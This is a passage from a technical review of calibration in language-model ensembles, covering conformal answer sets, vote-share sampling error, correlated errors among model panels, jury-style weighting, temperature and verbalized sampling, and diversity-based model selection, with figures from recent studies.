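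The final consensus was wrong more often when the models disagreed in the first round. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 24% of these ended in a wrong consensus, compared with only about 5% of the 2,195 questions on which they agreed from the start. A system that keeps only the final vote can't use this difference to estimate uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the models state for every option. Their method applies conformal prediction, which Epstein and colleagues used to widen intervals for numerical estimates, to choose a set of possible answers:

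1. Choose a round in advance and average the models' probabilities for each option in that round.
2. On n questions with known answers, compute 1 minus the average probability of the right option. This score is high when the models gave the right option little chance.
3. For a 95% target, sort the scores and take number 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q. With 99 questions, this is the 95th smallest score.
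4. For a new question, keep every option with an average probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, give it as the answer. If several remain, send them to a person. If none remains, send the whole question for review.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 95%, as long as the new questions resemble the labelled ones. This holds even if the stated probabilities are badly calibrated, because the labelled questions determine the threshold. Across all subjects, two further question sets and all four rounds, the answer sets contained the right answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time. Results slightly below 95% are normal with limited data.

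As with the intervals for numerical estimates, the 95% is an average over questions, so the set can miss the right answer on most hard questions and make up for it on easy ones. Fewer than 95% of the answers given automatically may be right, because sets with one option can miss more often than larger sets. The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round in which only one option remains.

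In the final round, the method left several options for 82% of the wrong unanimous answers and 32% of the right ones. These figures are averages, and the results vary widely by subject. In mathematics, the models agreed on a wrong answer to only 35 of 676 questions, or 5.2%. Because the method is allowed to miss the right answer 5% of the time, it can let nearly all of these errors through, and it flagged only four of them.

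In law, the threshold was so permissive that an option needed an average probability of only 0.3% to remain. The method flagged 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so a person would have had to review almost everything.

A simpler rule, flagging every answer with an average probability below 95%, worked about as well for deciding when to ask a person. It flagged 79% of the wrong unanimous answers and 27% of the right ones. Unlike this rule, the conformal method offers a guarantee and gives the reviewer a shortlist, although on law questions that list still contained about seven of the ten options on average.

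## How the number of members changes calibration

Adding members can make an ensemble's confidence better or worse calibrated, depending on how the system turns agreement into a probability. If it reports the vote share, more members reduce random noise, but only up to a point. If it treats each vote as new evidence, confidence keeps rising with every member, often far beyond accuracy. Averaged probabilities tend to be underconfident instead when members have separate evidence (see the section on forecasting agents).

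### Sampling error in the vote share

Suppose a model would give a certain answer 70% of the time if someone could sample it without limit. The vote share from n samples varies around that figure with a standard error of:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model gives an answer with probability p = 0.7, the share of independent samples containing that answer has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points for 10 samples, 6.5 for 50 and 4.6 for 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

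The formula misses this uncertainty when the vote is unanimous, because an observed share of 100% gives an error of zero. A better estimate treats every underlying share from 0% to 100% as equally likely before sampling. If k of n samples give the answer, its expected underlying share is (k + 1) / (n + 2). For ten out of ten, that is 11/12, or about 92%, and there is still a 5% chance that the share is below 76%. For fifty out of fifty, the expected share is about 98%.

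Small samples also push the vote share upwards, because the system picks the winner after seeing the votes. A single sample always has a vote share of 100%. Take a model that gives its preferred answer to every yes-or-no question 80% of the time, and suppose that the preferred answer is right on 60% of the questions:

| Samples | Average vote share | Majority right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
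| 1 | 100% | 56.0% | 44 |
| 3 | 84.0% | 57.9% | 26 |
| 5 | 81.4% | 58.8% | 23 |
| 9 | 80.3% | 59.6% | 21 |
| unlimited | 80% | 60% | 20 |

Nine samples remove nearly all of the overconfidence caused by noise. The remaining 20 points of overconfidence are the difference between how consistent the model is and how often it is right. More samples don't reduce this difference, because they only measure the consistency more precisely.

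Sampling noise accounted for very little of the error in Ding's audit. For a fixed answer, it adds p(1 − p)/n to the Brier score on average, where p is the probability that the model gives that answer and n is the number of samples. GPT-4.1's vote share on GPQA averaged 89%, so with 50 samples the noise contributed at most about 0.89 × 0.11 / 50 ≈ 0.002 to a Brier score of 0.42. The model's ECE was 0.41 in both the main study, which used 50 samples, and the small rerun, which used 20.

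Extra samples also can't correct the vote on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on 6.6% of MATH-500 problems, the model gave the right answer at least once but a wrong one more often. Measuring how common such questions are requires a set of labelled questions, not just unlabelled votes.

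Ranking keeps improving with extra samples for somewhat longer than average confidence does. In tests by Del and colleagues, going from two samples to five raised the AUROC of the vote share by about 0.06 in both mathematics and the humanities. Going from five to eight added only 0.03 in mathematics and 0.02 in the humanities.

### Ten to twenty samples on medical images

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, looked for the point where extra samples stop improving calibration. They tested eight open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on 2,012 questions about medical images. A third were yes-or-no questions and the rest needed a short free-text answer. A language model grouped answers with the same meaning, and the confidence in an answer was its group's share of the votes.

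Byun and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from the smaller models and 20 from the models with over 30 billion parameters. To simulate smaller samples without running the models again, they treated the observed vote share as the true probability of the winning answer and drew its number of votes from a binomial distribution, 1,000 times for each sample size. ECE fell and AUROC rose as the number of samples increased, but 10 to 20 samples were enough for stable results, and going up to 100 added little.

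The simulation keeps the same winning answer throughout, so a simulated single sample can give that answer a vote share of 0%. In real use, a single sample's answer always has 100% of the vote, and a small set of samples may pick a different winner. The simulated results for one to five samples may therefore be inaccurate. The finding for 10 to 20 samples is more reliable, because with that many samples the winner changes only when the vote is close.

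The models were not well calibrated even with enough samples for a stable estimate. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average vote share of 94% but an accuracy of 61%. Even InternVL3-8B, which had the lowest ECE, had an average vote share of 81% and an accuracy of 62%.

Recalibrating on labelled questions improved calibration much more than drawing more samples. On free-text questions, fitting a logistic curve reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.10, measured with a variant of ECE that uses equally large groups. Its AUROC stayed at 0.64. A related correction, which also used a score for whether the answer depended on the image, got most of its benefit from 10 to 25 labelled examples and improved little beyond 100 to 200. Once a system draws 10 or 20 samples per question, labelling a few dozen questions will probably improve its calibration more than further sampling.

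### Votes counted as independent evidence

A system can also work out its confidence from the accuracy of the members. Suppose that independent voters are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. As with forecasters who have separate evidence, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 7/3, and each vote against it divides them by 7/3. If the majority leads by d votes:

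P(majority is right) = 1 / (1 + (3/7)^d)

| Votes | Vote share | Lead | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | 100% | 2 | 84.5% |
| 8 to 6 | 57% | 2 | 84.5% |
| 7 to 3 | 70% | 4 | 96.7% |
| 14 to 6 | 70% | 8 | 99.9% |

Under these ideal conditions, the chance that the majority is wrong depends only on its lead in votes. Seven votes out of ten and fourteen out of twenty are the same share, but the larger panel is about 30 times less likely to be wrong because its majority leads by eight votes instead of four. Vote share is therefore a poor measure of confidence, and it becomes more underconfident as the panel grows.

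The calculation breaks down when votes depend on one another. If ten of the twenty voters simply copied the other ten, a result of 14 to 6 would contain no more evidence than 7 to 3. Common causes can do more damage than copying in pairs. Suppose that on 40% of questions, something in the question leads all members to the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that they vote independently on the rest. The errors of any two members then have a correlation of 0.4, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine AI judges. These are the results for unanimous votes:

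| Members | Probability if independent | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.7% | 78.1% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 71.2% |

As the panel grows, the formula assigns more confidence to a unanimous vote, even though such a vote becomes less reliable. Ten independent voters rarely all agree, so when ten members do, the most likely reason is their common cause. In that case, their agreement provides about as much evidence as one vote.

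Sasahara and colleagues simulated a less extreme kind of dependence, in which correlated hidden scores determine whether each member is right. Fourteen independent members, each right 70% of the time, would give a unanimous wrong answer about once in 20 million questions. A correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores raised this to about once in 2,000, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to once in 66. Kohli's real panel shows the same pattern, with 51 unanimous errors where independent errors would have produced less than one.

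A rough correction is to multiply the log odds by the ratio of effective votes to actual votes. With a correlation of 0.39, ten members count as about 2.2 independent votes and twenty count as about 2.4, because of the ceiling described in the section on judges. The corrected probability is 68% for a 7-to-3 vote and 69% for a 14-to-6 vote, so the ten extra members barely change it.

The repair can also be wrong, because a correlation doesn't show which votes are dependent. In the example with a common cause, members split only when they vote independently, so after a 7-to-3 vote the majority has a 97% chance of being right, and 68% is far too low. It is safer to measure how often the majority is right at each vote split on labelled questions.

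### A jury with 99% confidence and 77% accuracy

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, built a system that multiplies evidence in this way. It combines nine open models with up to 3 billion parameters and learns how much to trust each one without an answer key. It is a version of the Dawid–Skene method that Kohli tried on judges:

1. Sample eight answers from each model for every question.
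2. Start by assuming that every model has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that each of its answers has a 60% chance of being right.
3. Use the reliabilities to calculate a probability for each candidate answer.
4. Set each model's new reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reliabilities stop changing.

For a new question, the score of candidate answer v is:

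score(v) = Σ_e w_e × p_e(v), where w_e = ln(m π_e / (1 − π_e))

Here p_e(v) is the share of model e's samples that gave v, π_e is the model's reliability, and m is the number of other candidates. The probability of v is proportional to exp(8 × score(v)). The factor of 8 treats each sample as a separate piece of evidence.

On 1,560 questions covering exams, science, mathematics and everyday situations, the system was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and 63.0% for a majority vote. But its average confidence was 99.1%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.223.

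Even samples from a single model can produce this overconfidence. If a model with a reliability of 0.7 answers a four-option question with A six times and B twice, each sample for A multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.7 × 3 / 0.3 = 7. A leads by four samples, so the odds are 7⁴ = 2,401 to 1, and A gets a probability of 99.96%. The calculation treats the eight samples as independent, although they share all of the model's misconceptions.

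Rozza and colleagues also tried counting each model's eight samples as a single piece of evidence, which replaces the 8 in the exponent with 1. In the example, A's probability drops to 54%. In the experiment, average confidence fell to 91.7% and the ECE to 0.155, while accuracy hardly changed, at 76.7%. The system was still about 15 percentage points overconfident, probably largely because it treated the nine models as independent. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 points more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

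This more cautious count has a drawback with small groups. Rozza and colleagues tested all 84 possible groups of three models. In 58 of them, the method estimated reliabilities so low that a model's vote counted against its own answer, and accuracy fell to an average of 16%. Counting all eight samples separately avoided this in every group. It may therefore be better to learn the reliabilities with the full count and then recalibrate the final confidence on labelled questions. Rozza and colleagues recommend recalibration but don't report how well it works.

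Adding models improved accuracy. With the full count, groups of three were on average 0.7 points less accurate than their best member, but groups of five were 1.3 points more accurate, groups of seven 1.8 points and all nine models together 1.9 points. The study doesn't report calibration for the smaller groups.

### Why even ideal panels look divided

A user who sees the individual votes may lose confidence as a panel grows, even when the majority is becoming more reliable. Sasahara and colleagues studied this for independent members who are each right with probability p on a yes-or-no question. They define visible dissent as a split with at least two votes on each side, so a lone dissenter doesn't count. With K members and q = 1 − p, its probability is:

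P(split) = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one member is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink towards zero as K grows, so a large enough panel almost always splits unless its members are perfect. With 20 members who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel still splits on 61% of questions.

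As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, but at different rates. In a large panel of K members with accuracy p and error rate q = 1 − p, the chance of seeing no split shrinks roughly as p^K, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly as (2√(pq))^K. The rates are equal when p = 2√(pq), or p = 4q, which is an accuracy of 80%. At 70% accuracy, p is 0.70 and 2√(pq) is about 0.92, so a split becomes nearly certain faster. At 90%, the values are 0.90 and 0.60, so a correct majority becomes nearly certain faster.

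If members are less than 80% accurate, adding enough of them makes a split more likely than a correct majority. At 80% accuracy or above, this never happens. It first happens with 6 members at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. Voting doesn't stop working at these sizes, because a split and a correct majority usually occur together. With 14 members at 70% accuracy, the panel splits on 95% of questions and its majority is right on 94%.

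Under these conditions, disagreement is mostly a normal result of asking imperfect members. As members are added, the vote share settles near 70% while the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. The size of the lead still matters, since an 8-to-6 vote is right only 84.5% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues suggest testing displays that explain how much disagreement to expect, but they haven't yet studied how people react to them.

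Real question sets mix easy and hard questions, which changes the results even if the members are independent on each question. Suppose 14 members are 51% accurate on half of the questions and 89% accurate on the other half. Their average accuracy is again 70%, but the majority is right only 76% of the time instead of 94%, and splits occur on 73% of questions instead of 95%.

A panel that splits less often than the formula predicts may have correlated members. In the simulations with 14 members at 70% accuracy, the split rate fell from 95% to 82.5% when the correlation between hidden scores was 0.2, and to 63% when it was 0.5. Using the split rate to check for correlation requires an estimate of the members' accuracy. Easy questions or unequal members can also lower the split rate, and some kinds of correlation raise it. Nobody has yet validated this check on real panels.

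### Tested sizes and plateaus

Few studies vary the size of an ensemble and measure calibration at each size, so most of the plateaus below are in accuracy, ranking or the error of an estimate. Studies of debate mostly vary the number of rounds, not the number of agents. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let their teams debate Fermi estimates for three rounds, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question did not change.

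| Ensemble | Sizes tested | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share of repeated samples | 1–100 samples | 10–20 samples |
| Semantic entropy | usually 10 samples | later than 10 if answers have many meanings |
| Repeated numerical estimates | 1–30 samples | about 5 samples |
| Prompted agents | usually 5–10 agents | not tested |
| Copies with different weights | 1–16 copies | accuracy at 8; ECE still falling at 16 |
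| Different models | usually 2–5 models | no clear test |
| Panels of judges | 5–21 judges | about 2–3 effective votes |
| Forecasting agents | 1–50 forecasts | most gains by 5, little after 15 |
| Debating agents | usually 3–7 agents, up to 12 rounds | agreement often near its peak after 1–3 rounds |

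## Ways to make members differ, compared

Members of an ensemble can differ in their wording, answers or errors, but only differences in errors expose mistakes. "It was 1942" and "The year was 1942" differ only in wording. Samples that give 1941, 1942 and 1943 differ in their answers, which shows that the model is unsure of the year. Members differ in their errors if, when one gets a question wrong, the others tend to be right or make a different mistake. Measuring this requires questions with known answers, so many studies of diversity measure wording or meaning instead.

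An example in *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows how much a vote's accuracy can depend on whether the wrong answers differ. Suppose a model has given 8 right and 12 wrong answers to a question, and a system draws 9 of the 20 at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the wrong answers are all the same and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

### Why the outputs are so similar

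Samples from one model often vary little because of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into an assistant. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this loss of variety to the human ratings used in post-training. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful, which suggests that people prefer familiar text.

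If ratings reward familiarity with a weight of α, the ideal result of training on them is:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. If several answers are equally good, the last factor cancels out, and training has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. With γ = 3, three equally good answers with base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up with 78%, 17% and 5%.

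The same could happen on factual questions if raters can't tell which answer is right. Agreement would then rise without a gain in accuracy, as Ding suspected with GPT-4.1. Neither study tested this.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. On a scale where 100% means completely dissimilar, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after training on preferences.

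Different models can also produce similar text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity between numerical representations of the responses, on a scale where unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble of different models may therefore lack real diversity.

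Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the effect. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so they get high similarity scores even if their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs of ordinary responses exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. In a newer set of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river, but nobody has measured how often people would do the same.

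Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that text can become more varied without containing more ideas. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety across all the responses rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which was within the margin of error.

### What each method changes

| Method | What differs between members | Extra cost | Main result |
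|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | random choice of tokens | none per sample | lower vote share, usually the same winner |
| Several answers with probabilities | answers within one response | longer responses, but fewer calls | more varied text, better calibration in some tests |
| Varied questions and roles | the prompt | writing and checking the prompts, sometimes many more calls | modest gains in ranking, seldom tested at equal cost |
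| Copies with different weights | some or all weights | training and access to the weights | better calibration, but many errors remain shared |
| Different models | training and weights | calls to several models | better detection of confident errors, mixed effects on accuracy |
| Models selected with labelled questions | which models take part | thousands of labelled questions in the main test | slightly fewer errors than the best model |

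*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers to paraphrased questions improved calibration, which further supports varying prompts.

### Temperature and the vote share

In the customer-support example at the start, raising the temperature made the top option less likely, but it was still the most likely one. The same holds for any single-token answer, so with enough samples the same answer always gets the most votes, though its share is smaller. If that answer is wrong, raising the temperature lowers the confidence in it but doesn't correct it.

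The effect of temperature is harder to predict for longer responses, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer and temperature changes their probabilities by different amounts. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) found that temperature rarely changed an ensemble's final answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that raising it made single samples less accurate but made votes among many samples more accurate, often with a peak at a temperature near 1.

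Raising the temperature can reduce confidence substantially. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, sampled an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model ten times on each of 296 questions at ten temperatures. The average vote share fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to about 1.6.

Temperature can therefore be used to recalibrate confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested this on models trained to describe another model's internal state and asked to name a secret word. The method sets the temperature at which the average vote share matches accuracy on a few labelled words. Five words were enough to bring the ECE on other words close to the best value at any tested temperature. That temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 depending on the model, so a setting that works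 for one model may not suit another.

Varied samples can still miss the same errors. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), a model searched 100 data tables for faulty entries, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. On average, two samples shared 68% of their flagged entries. Yet voting across the samples did worse than the average sample on 62 of the tables, and it helped no more on tables where the samples varied more. The samples at 0.7 also missed the entries that the model missed at temperature 0.

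Mixing temperatures is more useful when a system can check answers, for example by running a program's tests, because one right answer is then enough. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On some questions, the chance of success fell as the temperature rose from 0. On others, it was zero at temperature 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. The best mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. Most of this advantage disappeared when they tuned a single temperature to the number of samples.

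These gains may not carry over to voting. If each sample has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of ten is right 89% of the time. But if each sample also has a 60% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, that answer will usually win the vote.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes the request rather than the random draws. The user asks the model for, say, five responses sampled from the full range of possibilities, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives something closer to the range it learned before post-training.

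Some evidence suggests that models can describe distributions they fail to sample from. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the requested distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) says earlier work found that this collapse worsens with every stage of post-training, although the same models describe the requested distribution correctly.

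In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one response at a time. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as "Name a US state". With 100 answers per question, the method found more of the right answers, and almost all its answers were correct. It needed only five calls per question, because each returned 20 answers.

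Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling, which asks for a list of answers with probabilities, may come from asking for a list. When people rated the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For stories, the plain list hardly helped (2.76, against 2.74 for separate requests), but adding probabilities raised the rating to 3.06. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the first 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with a plain request for all of them and 87% with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

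Greater variety can also lower quality. In *Creative Priming* (2026), verbalized sampling reduced an AI judge's average score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4.

When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, the probabilities it stated, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Such probabilities are useful for imitating the range of things people write, but they are a poor measure of whether an answer is right, because a popular myth can appear more often than the truth.

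For questions with one right answer, the prompt should ask how likely each answer is to be correct. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that asking for a probability distribution over possible answers gave better calibration than asking for a single confidence figure. Wang and Zhang's comparison of prompts, described earlier, gave a similar result. A system shouldn't count the different answers in one list as separate votes, because each would get one vote whatever its stated probability. Averaging the stated probabilities over several separately sampled lists avoids this problem.

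### Choosing models by joint information

None of these methods gives the model new knowledge. Other models may have knowledge it lacks, but the most accurate models often make the same mistakes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu therefore choose models by how much information their answers provide together (*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, 2026).

They describe correlated errors with the kind of hidden scores that Chen fitted to joint failures, in which a model is wrong when its score is too low. Model j's score is:

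Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j

U is a random number shared by all the models, ξ_j is a random number for model j alone, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation between any two models' scores is ρ.

As the ensemble grows, the individual numbers average out but U remains. If U is low enough, more than half the models are wrong, however many there are. For models with accuracy a, the error rate of even an unlimited ensemble is therefore:

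minimum error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured among 12 models on medical questions, the minimum is about 13%. One model alone would be wrong 20% of the time.

Their selection method has four steps:

1. Collect every model's answers to labelled true-or-false questions.
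2. Start with the model whose answers reveal most about the right answer.
3. Add the model whose answers reveal most beyond what the chosen models already reveal, and repeat until the ensemble is full.
4. For each pattern of answers, such as "true, true, false", return whichever label was right more often for that pattern in the labelled data.

The amount revealed is the mutual information, or the reduction in entropy from knowing the answers. If the models' errors don't depend on which label is right, the gain from adding model j to a set S is:

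gain = I(Y; X_j) − I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)

Y is the right answer, X is the models' answers and E is their errors. The gain rises with the new model's accuracy and falls as its answers become more similar to those of the models already chosen. The last term adjusts this penalty to account for dependence between the models' errors, because a known pattern of errors can help work out the right answer.

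Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of exam questions, MedMCQA (medicine) and MMLU (many subjects), which they turned into true-or-false questions. The table shows error rates with five models for MedMCQA and six for MMLU.

| Choice of models | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 16.9% | 15.0% |
| Most accurate models | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Models chosen by joint information | 16.3% | 14.1% |

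Combining the most accurate models was no better than using the best one. Choosing models by joint information lowered the error by only 0.6 and 0.9 points compared with the best model, and took five or six times as many calls. These differences are approximate, because the figures for the best model come from a single run and the others are averages. The comparison also left out repeated samples of the best model.

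Adding more models eventually made the results worse. With all 13 models, the error on MMLU rose to 17.1%. Thirteen true-or-false answers can form 8,192 patterns, but the method had only 8,000 labelled questions to learn the right label for each pattern.

### Predicting shared errors from unrelated text

Labelled questions aren't always available, so it would help to predict shared errors from ordinary text. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this with a compression program. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then:

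distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts that each compress to 100 bytes have a distance of 0.3 if they compress to 130 bytes together, and 1 if they compress to 200. Length and character frequencies also affect this distance, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the text.

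They measured this structural difference on 100 open-ended requests for 38 models, then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. They also compared structurally diverse groups of five models with random groups of similar accuracy. Negative numbers mean fewer shared or wrong answers.

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of structural difference with shared errors, at equal accuracy | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |
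| The same, also at equal difference in meaning | −0.216 | −0.309 to −0.122 |
| Correlation of difference in meaning with shared errors, at equal accuracy | −0.019 | −0.108 to +0.070 |
| Change in agreement on a wrong answer when all five models fail | −0.040 | −0.092 to +0.011 |
| The same, at a fixed level of difference in meaning | −0.017 | −0.039 to +0.004 |
| Change in wrong majority answers per 100 questions | −1.26 | −2.17 to −0.35 |

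Models whose responses differed more in structure shared somewhat fewer errors. Difference in meaning had no clear relation to shared errors, which is a reason not to treat the Hivemind study's similarity scores as a measure of shared mistakes. The structural relation was modest, and it weakened to between −0.106 and −0.128 when Tieman and Markou used stronger models to measure meaning. It also weakened with two simpler compression programs.

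The evidence for groups of five is mixed. When all five models failed, the chosen groups agreed on a wrong answer slightly less often, but both intervals include zero. The results were clearer for the majority vote, where the chosen groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. When Tieman and Markou required four of the five models to agree, the chosen groups mainly left more questions unanswered, and they were no more accurate on the ones they answered.

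### Quality and diversity at equal cost

Adding a weaker model can lower an ensemble's accuracy even if the model's errors are independent of the other members' errors. Suppose the best member is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two others are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker members sometimes outvote the best one when it is right. To improve on 90%, both would need more than 75% accuracy. Giving the best member enough weight to prevent the loss would make it decide every question alone.

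Averaged forecasts involve a similar trade-off. Replacing a member with a less accurate one helps only if it increases the variance among the members' forecasts more than it increases their average error, according to the relation in the section on forecasting agents.

Turkmen and colleagues found that favouring diversity too strongly can make an ensemble less accurate. One of their baselines rewarded accuracy and penalised similar answers, without the correction for dependent errors. On the medical questions, it soon added models that were only 66% to 67% accurate, and its error levelled off at about 17.3%, higher than that of the best model alone.

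Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) found evidence for mixtures in *Wisdom of the Machines*, where three models could do better than many samples of one at lower cost. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL 72B and Llama 3.2 11B estimated people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs. The median of one answer from each model at temperature 0 was closer to the truth than 68% of individual answers. On the two weight tasks, the researchers also drew 75 samples per model, 15 at each of five temperatures, but this reduced the error only slightly compared with a single answer. It was also too expensive to be competitive, because they sent the photograph again for every sample.

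In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median was closer than any of them. Whether errors cancel this way depends on the task. All fifteen models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested on Fermi questions overestimated on average. In the photograph study, single models sometimes had a lower error than the trio, though none was best on every task. The study is small, with only three models and 100 photographs per task. Better information could matter more than either kind of variety, since adding the product's title cut the trio's average price error from 88% to 45%.

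In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, no mixture of models clearly beat a team of the same size that used only the best model. However, Hamidieh and colleagues detected errors better with answers from five models than with the same number of answers from one. A mixture can therefore be useful for checking an answer even when the best model should supply it.

Both comparisons use the same number of answers per method, but this doesn't make the costs equal, because models differ in price and output length. A fairer test would give each method the same budget and measure accuracy and calibration on the same questions.
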